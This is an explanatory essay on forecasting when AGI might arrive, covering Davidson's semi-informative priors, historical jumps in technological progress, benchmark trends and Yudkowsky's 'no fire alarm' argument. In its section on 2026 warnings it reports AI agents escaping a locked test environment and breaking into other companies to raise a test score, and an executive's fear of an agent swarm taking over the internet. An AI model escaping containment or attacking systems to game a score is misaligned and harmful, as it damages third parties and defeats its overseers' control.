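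| Technologies with a very large impact that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Not many can arrive in one decade | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 falls each year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

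For the reference class he trusts most, Davidson lists eleven achievements of science and engineering, with a median time to completion of 75 years. If every such effort eventually succeeded, that median would suggest a first-trial probability of about 1/76. But the list leaves out fields that never achieved their aims, so he lowers his estimate to 1/300. He is clearly right to lower it, but the size of the reduction is his own judgment. Using 1/76 would have put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 10% instead of 4%.

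The second class is a check on the method. AGI isn't the only great technology that scientists are working towards, and a forecaster could apply the same steps to each of the others. Davidson supposes that there were ten such technologies in 2020 and expects, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. If the steps led to a forecast of several, the method would be flawed. A first-trial probability of 1/100 would just meet his limit if each field had already failed for a hundred years, since that would halve its yearly chance to 1/200. He has very little confidence in the exact numbers.

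Davidson's third class draws on a common objection to the idea that AGI will come soon, which is that its effects would be enormous and history contains very few changes of that size. He assumes that there have been two, and that the chance of another in any year depends on how much technology advances that year. The result is an upper limit on the probability of AGI, because AGI can't be more likely than a transformative technology of any kind. He admits that the true number of comparable changes may be zero.

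The data are best for mathematics. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) took conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed and settled each one. Its statistical method also includes conjectures that are still open, whereas Davidson's list of eleven achievements can't account for failed technologies. The half-life was about 100 years, meaning that half the conjectures were still open a century after they were proposed. At a steady rate, that gives an open conjecture about a 1 in 145 chance of being settled each year, close to the 1 in 170 that Davidson uses.

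AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort these figures. For example, a conjecture settled within a month may never become famous enough for Wikipedia. Davidson gives the class the least weight because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. So his best data come from the class he considers least relevant, and he relies most on the class where he must guess how many failures are missing.

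He didn't use a formula to combine the four classes. His preferred range runs from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. He adds that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A year in which ten people work on a problem should count for less than one in which ten thousand do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial in two other ways, and both give a higher probability.

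Here, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He uses percentages because he has no idea whether AGI will take a million years of work or a billion, and thinks each doubling of the total is about as likely to succeed as the last. A field that grows at a steady rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more.

For a typical field he assumes growth of 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. For AI he assumes 11%, based on the growth in published papers. AI research then gets about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 160 typical years, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as about 40. Putting these into the formula gives

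40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1) ≈ 8%

which is nearly double the 4.2% from calendar years. The extra failures count against AGI, but the extra chances still to come more than make up for them.

The other kind of trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far. To compare computing power with research, Davidson uses a result from OpenAI. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a standard image recognition test by a factor of 44, which is between five and six halvings, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power.

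He then estimates past and future growth in computing power. The largest system of 2020 was GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train, and a dollar bought a hundred billion times as much computing as in 1956. He expected that by 2036 computing prices would fall by another factor of 100 and the largest budget would reach between $100 million and $100 billion. At his exchange rate, growth in computing power up to 2020 equaled roughly 195 years of typical research, and growth to 2036 would add another 37 to 70. These estimates give a 7% to 12% chance of AGI.

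His central estimate for this kind of trial is higher still, at 15%, because he averages that result with three others based on biology. Under one, there is an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in its first thirty years. Another uses the computation done by all our ancestors' nervous systems, back to the first animals that had them. Davidson doesn't literally believe any of these hypotheses, and he grants that they depart from the spirit of a method that is supposed to ignore how AI works. They also raise the result partly because they start counting trials very late, which leaves few failures. It would be hard to defend 15% from the historical record alone.

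### How several rules become one forecast

A forecaster who can't choose between these rules can give each a weight, but she should adjust the weights before averaging the rules' forecasts for 2036. Some of the rules gave AGI a good chance of arriving before 2020. It didn't arrive, so she should give those rules less weight than she did at the start.

Suppose that in 1956 she gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1,000. The first implies a 61% chance that AGI will still be missing at the end of 2020, and the second a 94% chance. When 2020 ends without AGI, the first rule's weight falls to

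0.61/(0.61 + 0.94) ≈ 39%

and the second's rises to 61%. Her forecast for 2036 is then 0.39 × 8.9% + 0.61 × 1.5%, or 4.4%. If she had left the weights alone, it would have been 5.2%.

If one of the rules is that AGI is impossible, the person who starts out more optimistic about early success can end up with the lower forecast. Suppose two people each start out 20% sure that AGI is impossible. The first thinks that, if it is possible, it has a 1/100 chance of arriving in the first year, and the second thinks 1/10. After 64 years without AGI, the first should be 29% sure that it is impossible, and the second 67% sure. The second then gives a slightly lower probability of AGI by 2036, 5.9% compared with 6.3%.

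In his central case, Davidson gives starting weights of 30% each to calendar years, researchers and computing power, and 10% to impossibility. This produces his headline figure, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and a 20% chance by 2100. In his low case, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, leaves out computing power and doubles the weight on impossibility, which gives 1% by 2036. In his high case, he uses 1/100 and mostly starts counting in 2000 or later, which gives 18%. He chose all these weights by intuition, so the range from 1% to 18% shows how far his own judgment could reasonably move. It doesn't mean the true chance is very likely to be inside it.

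### Whether the trials mean anything

AI research is not a series of identical attempts. Someone with far better computers and sixty years of other people's results to build on has at least some chance of building AGI, while the scientists at Dartmouth had none in 1957. Davidson agrees but says a more realistic model gives much the same answer for the 2020s and 2030s.

To test this, he imagines that AGI requires several achievements, each with an unknown difficulty. Early success then becomes almost impossible, because researchers would have to finish them all at once. He keeps the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at about 25%, as in the simple model with 1/300, so lowering the probability in the early decades raises it in the later ones. The chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. A version in which researchers must finish the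 steps in order gives similar results.

These models give similar results to the simple one only because, as with the hypothetical four-stage project, they assume nobody knows how much is left to do. The answer would change a great deal if we knew that certain achievements were still missing. Under Laplace's generous rule, one missing achievement has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. The chance that two unrelated achievements both arrive by then is 4%, and for three it is 0.8%. Someone confident that AGI needs three unrelated breakthroughs has good reason to choose a probability well below Davidson's 8%.

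A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* makes a more basic complaint. They don't think it makes sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability or connect it to the success of later trials, and they conclude that the method is "useless".

Davidson has a good answer to part of this. The formula can describe how long someone thinks the whole effort will take, without dividing it into trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is the same as a 25% chance of success within the first century and an even chance within 299 years. Many people could say whether a serious field with a feasible goal has a 25% chance of reaching it in a hundred years, but few have an opinion about what could have happened in 1957. This also removes the problem of choosing between months and years, because the hundred-year figure stays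 the same however one divides the century.

It doesn't remove the commenter's doubt about where the 25% comes from. Davidson says that his judgments might not change much if the goal were slightly easier or harder, which is a weakness. A forecaster in 1956 who used 1/300 for both AGI and a computer chess champion would have given the chess champion only a 12% chance of arriving by 1997, when Deep Blue won. She could have chosen a higher number for chess, but she couldn't have used the formula to work out how much higher.

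Davidson uses the same freedom to answer another objection, that the method would take absurd goals seriously. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, and he doesn't want to give that goal a 4% chance of success by 2036. He would start counting trials much earlier, choose a lower first-trial probability, and put more weight on the chance that the goal is impossible. These choices are sensible, but he makes them because he already knows that alchemy is hopeless.

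A track record would be a better defence than any of these replies. Davidson suggests listing what people in 1920 expected to be the great advances of the century, applying the method to each, and checking whether the results were well calibrated. He hadn't done this when he published the report. The method shows what a set of judgments implies, but there is no evidence yet that the judgments are good.

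### The forecast at the end of 2026

The simple version of the method is easy to bring up to date. Suppose that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026. Researchers will then have failed for 70 years and have ten left before the end of 2036, so with a first-trial probability of 1/300 the chance is

10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379 ≈ 2.6%

Six years earlier, the forecast was 16/379, or 4.2%. The denominator hasn't changed, because there are still 80 years between 1956 and 2036. The forecast has fallen almost entirely because the deadline is closer. Six more years of failure lower the chance for the coming year only from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance for the next sixteen years is still 4.2%.

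Davidson did a similar calculation for his full model in 2021. He noted that the state of AI at the time might rule out AGI for the next few years, and that anyone who thought so could count those years as failures in advance. When he assumed no AGI by 2025, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

It seems odd that the forecast fell during these years, given what AI was achieving in mathematics. Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, and that another AI result, on the Jacobian conjecture, followed in July. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on August 1, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three more of Erdős's problems. Many mathematicians spoke of a phase transition in what AI can do.

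Davidson deliberately left all of this out of the calculation. He asks what someone should believe about AGI if she went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one letter a year. Each letter gives the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used, and whether anyone has built AGI. She has never heard of Deep Blue or GPT-3. The 2.6%, which is based only on the count of years, is a reasonable belief for her, but people who have read the news about AI should use that information too.

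One way to do so is with a likelihood ratio, which is the forecaster's estimate of how much more probable the progress of recent years would be if AGI were going to arrive by 2036 than if it weren't. A chance of 10/379 means odds of 10 to 369, and she multiplies the first number by her ratio. If her ratio is five, the odds become 50 to 369, or a chance of 12%. The ratios below are invented.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
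|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 37 | 50% |
| 100 | 73% |

To reach an even chance by 2036, she needs a ratio of about 37, or about 21 if she starts from Davidson's 4.6%. Anyone who expects AGI in the early 2030s, as the Metaculus forecasters do, must either think the evidence of progress is at least this strong or have started with a much higher first-trial probability than Davidson did.

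The ratio depends just as much on what would have happened if AGI were still far away. Deep Blue won at chess decades before a machine could hold a conversation, although some people saw its victory as a great step towards general intelligence. If AI could just as easily have mastered mathematics with AGI still fifty years away, the ratio for the 2026 results should be not far above 1. It should be higher if the results came from general systems that also improved at many unrelated tasks, because that would be less likely if AGI were distant.

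Some evidence should lower the forecast. In 2021 Davidson pointed out that AI was nowhere near as good as people at parenting, running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research, and he thought this made AGI less likely in the next few years than his formula implied. The point about research has weakened since then. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems himself, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". The other items on the list are still some evidence against AGI arriving soon, as is anything else that AI keeps failing to do.

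Davidson also mentions evidence from economics, which is mixed. Income per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, which is some reason to doubt that a technology able to replace human labour is about to disrupt that trend. But several models of the world economy over much longer periods predict that growth will speed up a great deal this century.

The forecaster should avoid counting the same progress twice. If AI keeps settling old conjectures, the yearly rate that AI Impacts measured will rise, but the first-trial probability should still be based on the old rate. That rate is useful because it describes how long people took to solve hard problems without AI. The new results are evidence about AI itself, so they belong in the likelihood ratio.

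## Estimate how large a sudden jump could be

Davidson's formula gives the chance that AGI will arrive by a certain date, but it doesn't show whether AI would improve steadily until then or leap ahead at the end. A leap would leave people less time to react, and forecasts based on the earlier trend would give too late a date for AGI.

People who call an advance sudden may mean that a measured trend jumped, that it began to rise faster and kept doing so, or that the advance surprised them. Any of these can happen without the others. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but no one built a larger one for about forty years. Land speed records rose by less than 2 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 miles per hour a year afterwards, yet no single record was more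 than ten years ahead of the long-run average. Wartime secrecy would have made the atomic bomb a surprise to the public even if explosives had been improving quickly for decades.

### Counting a jump in years

Grace and her colleagues measured each jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. A technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth a hundred years at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend:

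(800 − 600)/2 − 5 = 95 years

The researchers recorded every jump of at least ten years. They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand out from any plausible continuation of it.

They applied this to 38 trends that they had picked as likely to contain a jump. Twenty had a jump of more than ten years, and 12 had a robust jump of more than a century. Ten events produced all of the robust jumps.

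| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
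| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The jump in explosives was one of the largest. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. If explosives had kept doubling in power every 500 years, reaching that level would have taken another eleven doublings, or about 5,600 years. (AI Impacts' figure of 7,000 comes from more detailed data.) If their power had instead risen in a straight line, the bomb was about three million years ahead of the trend. Neither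 figure means that chemical explosives would eventually have become that powerful, since nuclear weapons use a different source of energy. A jump can equal a huge number of years of earlier progress just because that progress was slow.

The transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the ocean in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Aeroplane speeds had risen more gradually, and AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in airspeed records until 1956. Grace explains that a plane's speed couldn't count towards the transatlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had that range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By 1919 planes had improved for sixteen years, and all of that improvement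 entered the record at once.

The missile made a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks someone could have predicted it. A missile needs great speed to coast across an ocean, so the first one with enough range was bound to be much faster than aeroplanes. Anyone who noticed that rockets were improving faster than planes could have forecast a large jump, even without knowing the year.

Some famous advances produced no jump. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin was widely available. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead. But the contest it won began in 2010, and two years of earlier results are too few to show that image recognition was improving steadily before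 AlexNet, so the finding isn't very reassuring.

### Why the rates are probably too high

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a robust large jump, but this isn't the chance that a typical technology will have one. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by offering a bounty, and studied some of those for which they could find data. AI Impacts therefore treats its rates as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Nobody knows how much the selection inflated them. The researchers may also have missed some jumps, which would make the rates too low, because they followed some trends for only part of their history.

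A yearly rate is more useful to a forecaster. On average, each trend had a 0.1% chance of a robust large jump in any year, or about 2% over twenty years (1 − 0.999²⁰). But most of the jumps the researchers found came after 1800. This may be only because later records are better. If it is because technology now advances faster, an average over many centuries could be too low for the present.

The number of jumps also depended on what was measured. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each. The other 22 averaged 0.7. People with enough money and desire can build something enormous without new technology. Grace's best explanation for the *Great Eastern* is that its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. Six trends tracked how well a product did its main job, and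 none of them had a jump of more than a century. General ability in AI seems closer to this group, which is some reason to expect smaller jumps, though six trends is a very small sample.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

People can usually find or deny a jump by choosing a suitable measure and period. Nuclear weapons jumped in power per pound but showed no clear improvement in power per dollar. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, when a ship took more than a week. For short messages, that jump equaled two thousand years of progress at the previous rate, but a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

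The assumed shape of the earlier trend can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing at a constant percentage rate. But British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if all ships followed the same curve, the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers judged for themselves when each trend began and what shape it had.

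The size of a jump depends on the measure, so it would be a mistake to quote 7,000 years as a fact about nuclear weapons in general. The study is still useful for measures that people had good reason to care about beforehand. A general who wanted to know what a single bomber could destroy needed to know explosive power per pound, and that did jump. Someone who wants to know whether AI will make a sudden jump should likewise choose the measure before looking at the data.

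### The jump of September 2024

One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

In the edition that Epoch AI used in mid-2026, the score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It reached 135.9 in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first gain was 4.2 points in 1.27 years, or about 3.3 points a year. The second was 5.9 points in only twelve weeks, or 0.23 years. By AI Impacts' method, the jump was

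5.9/3.3 − 0.23 ≈ 1.6 years

or roughly a year and a half.

Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. This faster improvement has mattered more than the initial jump. By June 2026, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models had reached 162, about 18 points above where the older line would have been. The jump accounts for fewer than 5 of those points.

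The estimate of a year and a half depends heavily on where the earlier trend begins. GPT-4 was unusually good for its time and led the index for about a year, longer than any model since. A trend that starts with GPT-4 therefore looks slow, which makes the next step look large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes scores for older models, so the trend can be recalculated from other starting points.

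| Trend begins with | Score then | Points a year until June 2024 | Size of the September 2024 jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 years |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 118.6 | 5.0 | 0.9 years |
| Google's GLaM, December 2021 | 109.0 | 8.3 | 0.5 years |

The scores are also uncertain. In its September 2026 data, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a 90% range of 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's score were at the bottom of that range, the jump would shrink to about seven months. If it were at the top, there would be no measured progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and so no earlier rate to measure the jump against.

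Three scores can't show whether progress broke from its trend or was accelerating smoothly all along. A longer series helps only a little. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with a plausible range from March 2023 to August 2024. But its analysis required the slower and faster trend lines to meet, so it couldn't have found a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed a gap between the lines. For three of the four measures it examined, including the index and METR's task lengths, a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep described the data best. On each measure, though, some smoothly accelerating curves did about as well.

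Those three measures depend mostly on mathematics and programming, where AI companies can check answers automatically and have concentrated their training. The fourth measure, a set of programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how to read such graphs, points out that a gain of five points at one level of the index may not be the same amount of improvement as five points at another, because the spacing of the units depends on the assumptions of a statistical model. The essay also suggests that several measures may have sped up together in 2024 because they share a fault.

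These results suggest a jump of between six and eighteen months, if there was a jump at all. AI Impacts would not have recorded it, since its minimum is ten years. That threshold is too high for a field moving as fast as AI. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. If that still holds, a jump of two years at the current rate would be 28 points, or between five and six doublings. An AI system that could complete one-hour tasks would be followed by one that could complete tasks of about 48 hours, which is more than a working week.

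### Why a single test can leap

Scores on individual benchmarks change much more abruptly than the index. AI systems often go from answering almost no questions correctly to answering almost all of them correctly within about a year. This pattern led Ord to doubt that test scores show how much work remains. Scores can rise this abruptly even when the underlying ability improves at a constant rate.

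Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results of each benchmark. If *C* is a model's index score, *D* is the score at which a model gets half the answers right, and *s* is the steepness of the curve, the expected share of correct answers is

1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose two benchmarks both have a *D* of 157, but one has a steepness of 0.4 and the other 0.1. These numbers are invented. The table shows what happens if the index rises by 7 points every six months.

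| Time | Index | Steep benchmark | Shallow benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 143 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 6 months | 150 | 6% | 33% |
| 12 months | 157 | 50% | 50% |
| 18 months | 164 | 94% | 67% |
| 24 months | 171 | 99.6% | 80% |

Someone who watched only the steep benchmark would see scores barely change for six months and then rise from 6% to 94% in a year. Extending a straight line from the first three scores, AI Impacts' method would give a jump of more than three and a half years, although the models' ability never jumped. A benchmark is steep when its questions are similarly difficult, because a model that can answer one can answer most of the others.

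The index doesn't leap in the same way because Epoch estimates each model's ability from all its results together. A rise from 6% to 50% on the steep benchmark is what the curve predicts for a model that has gained 7 points, so the index rises by 7. If a model did far better on one benchmark but no better on the rest, the other results would limit the rise in its score. When models approach full marks on one benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them, but harder benchmarks can. The index would leap only if models did much better than expected on many benchmarks at once.

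Companies and researchers also tend to notice the benchmarks that current models fail. They write new tests to be difficult, and AI companies then work on improving their models' scores. In a collection of recent benchmarks, many scores will therefore rise sharply from near zero, partly because of how people chose the tests.

A smooth index can hide a sudden change in what AI can do, just as smooth progress in aeroplanes hid the approach of transatlantic flight. Suppose a job requires twenty steps, and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If its success rate on each step rises to 99%, it will finish 82% of the time. AGI might arrive similarly, because by definition it needs virtually every human cognitive ability. If a system lacked only one, a modest advance could supply it while raising the index by only a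 point or two.

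## Decide whether a warning sign could tell you when to start

If a modest advance could complete AGI while barely moving an index, someone watching the index for a warning may not get one in time. Many people would still rather wait for a warning, arguing that AGI is too far away for anyone to do useful work on its dangers now and that some later event will show when to begin. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky replied that there will be no fire alarm. He predicted that until a working AGI exists, no sign will convince everyone that it is close and that it is time to act. He expected plenty of evidence before then, but thought people could dispute all of it.

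### What a fire alarm does

Yudkowsky borrowed the image from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, alone or in groups of three. According to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, they then let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

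Seventy-five percent of the people who were alone reported the smoke. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, according to CNM. When participants sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it, according to Yudkowsky's earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*.

If people in groups had behaved as they did alone, at least one person would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Only three of the eight groups reported it, which implies that each person's chance of reporting fell to about 15%. Eight groups are too few to measure that chance precisely, but if the true group rate had been 98%, the chance of five or more groups staying silent would have been less than one in a million.

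One explanation is that everyone hopes someone else will go first. Yudkowsky puts more weight on people's reluctance to look panicky. Each person acts calm while glancing at the others, and they all take the calm faces as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Yudkowsky can't remember ever leaving a building because of a fire alarm and finding a fire, and he considers smoke from under a door better evidence of fire. People obey alarms anyway because an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it, knows that the others hear it, and knows that the others know this, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. One reader of the essay replied that he normally ignores fire alarms. Another thought people respond mainly because they have practised since childhood, in which case even an arbitrary signal might work if people trained for it.

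Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he had read several replications and variations of the experiment and that the effect was "blatant", but he didn't name them. The podcast Skeptoid contrasts the result with a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and this was more likely when more people were present. The study wasn't a repeat of the smoke experiment, and a fight is much easier to recognise as an emergency than smoke from a vent, which might come from a faulty heater. Both results may therefore be right, with crowds failing to act mainly when the evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about AGI usually is.

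### Why the first feats mislead

Yudkowsky argues that an impressive feat by a machine is a poor alarm, because the first such feats will be the ones that turn out to be easier than people thought. To see this selection effect, suppose experts think each of ten tasks will take thirty years. Their average is right, but the tasks actually take 12, 16, 20 years and so on up to 48. When a machine does the first task after twelve years, an observer may conclude that AI is moving two and a half times as fast as expected. But the field is on schedule, and the first task is the one whose time the experts overestimated most.

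He thinks this happened when Deep Blue won at chess, which mostly showed that a computer could play chess without much general intelligence. He took more notice of AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, because its methods were more general. But we have only one history of AI to observe, so nobody could say how many years usually pass between a Go victory and AGI.

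The objection weakens as machines complete more of the list. In the invented example, machines have completed five of the ten tasks after thirty years, as the experts' average would suggest. An observer should therefore judge progress by a whole list written beforehand and give little weight to the first task completed.

By late 2026, AI was doing things that few people would have called easy. The AI blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and some of the LEAP experts had doubted that AI would solve any of them by 2040. A sceptic can still discount the result by saying that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check every step.

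### The two-year question

About a year before he wrote the essay, Yudkowsky heard a panel of famous AI researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them.

The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the program has to determine whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "big" to "small" reverses the answer. Guessing gets half of them right, and the best programs of the time scored between 50% and 60%. The researcher was confident that nobody would reach 80% or 90% within two years.

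Within months a program scored about 70%, but scores were still near that level when the two years ended, so the prediction was right. It wouldn't have held much longer, because language models reached about 90% by the end of 2019. The dishwasher prediction also held for its two years. Robot companies have since released videos of their machines unloading dishwashers, but a company can show only its best attempt, so the videos don't show how often the robots break plates.

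Both answers were therefore correct, which Yudkowsky couldn't have known in 2017. He based his argument on the panel's silence. He argued that if the panelists understood AI well enough to say what would be impossible in ten years, they should have had a list of easier predictions ready about the next two years.

This doesn't quite follow. Someone can be sure that nobody will run a mile in two minutes even if they don't know the fastest time a human could run. Naming the *least* impressive impossible feat requires finding the exact limit of what is possible, which is harder than recognizing that something is far beyond it. But Yudkowsky's question does expose a weakness in the panel's position, because they had no way to measure how far beyond the limit AGI was.

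The question may be most useful for collecting forecasts. Every answer is a confident prediction that something will not happen by a certain date, and the scored collections of old forecasts lack predictions of this kind. If someone asked a hundred researchers every year, they could calculate the first failure rate after two years. One reader of the essay suggested a similar survey, which would ask researchers what they were confident would not happen within a given number of years and what would count as their personal fire alarm. Another reader would have added a question about how much warning that alarm would give.

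### The public warnings of 2026

In 2026 the people building the most advanced AI systems began to warn about the risks themselves. In June OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow AI development if necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents did this to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training.

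A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to help develop tools for slowing AI if this ever becomes necessary. The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives also signed. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprints a count from the first evening, when about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. These shares are small, but a public list of names partly serves as an alarm, since everyone who signs can see who else is worried.

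Yudkowsky's co-author Soares thought the letter understated the danger. In his view, experts disagreed about whether AI had a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed like that about the risk of it collapsing.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow how quickly they make AI more capable, because AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack showed him what a swarm of agents might do. He worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside every leading company, then adds coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally among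 governments. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

Amodei also defends not having slowed down earlier. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because AI was then too weak for researchers to learn much from it about dangerous systems. Studying it for that purpose would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. This is a good argument for waiting for a sign before slowing down, but it does little to justify waiting to prepare, because governments could have started work in 2023 on the tools that the July letter requested.

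On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic delayed the training by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become.

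Politicians were divided. In September the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the recent incidents a "warning shot to us all". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back.

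Other critics distrusted the source. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the second essay came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Its author concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

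Yudkowsky had described what he expected to see shortly before AGI, and the table compares this with the situation in early December 2026.

| Yudkowsky's expectation in 2017 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No sign before AGI itself will settle the argument | Correct so far |
| Heads of major AI groups will still write articles dismissing fears of total destruction | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are calling for a slower pace |
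| Sceptics will say that no AI writes computer science papers or holds a sensible conversation | AI does both |
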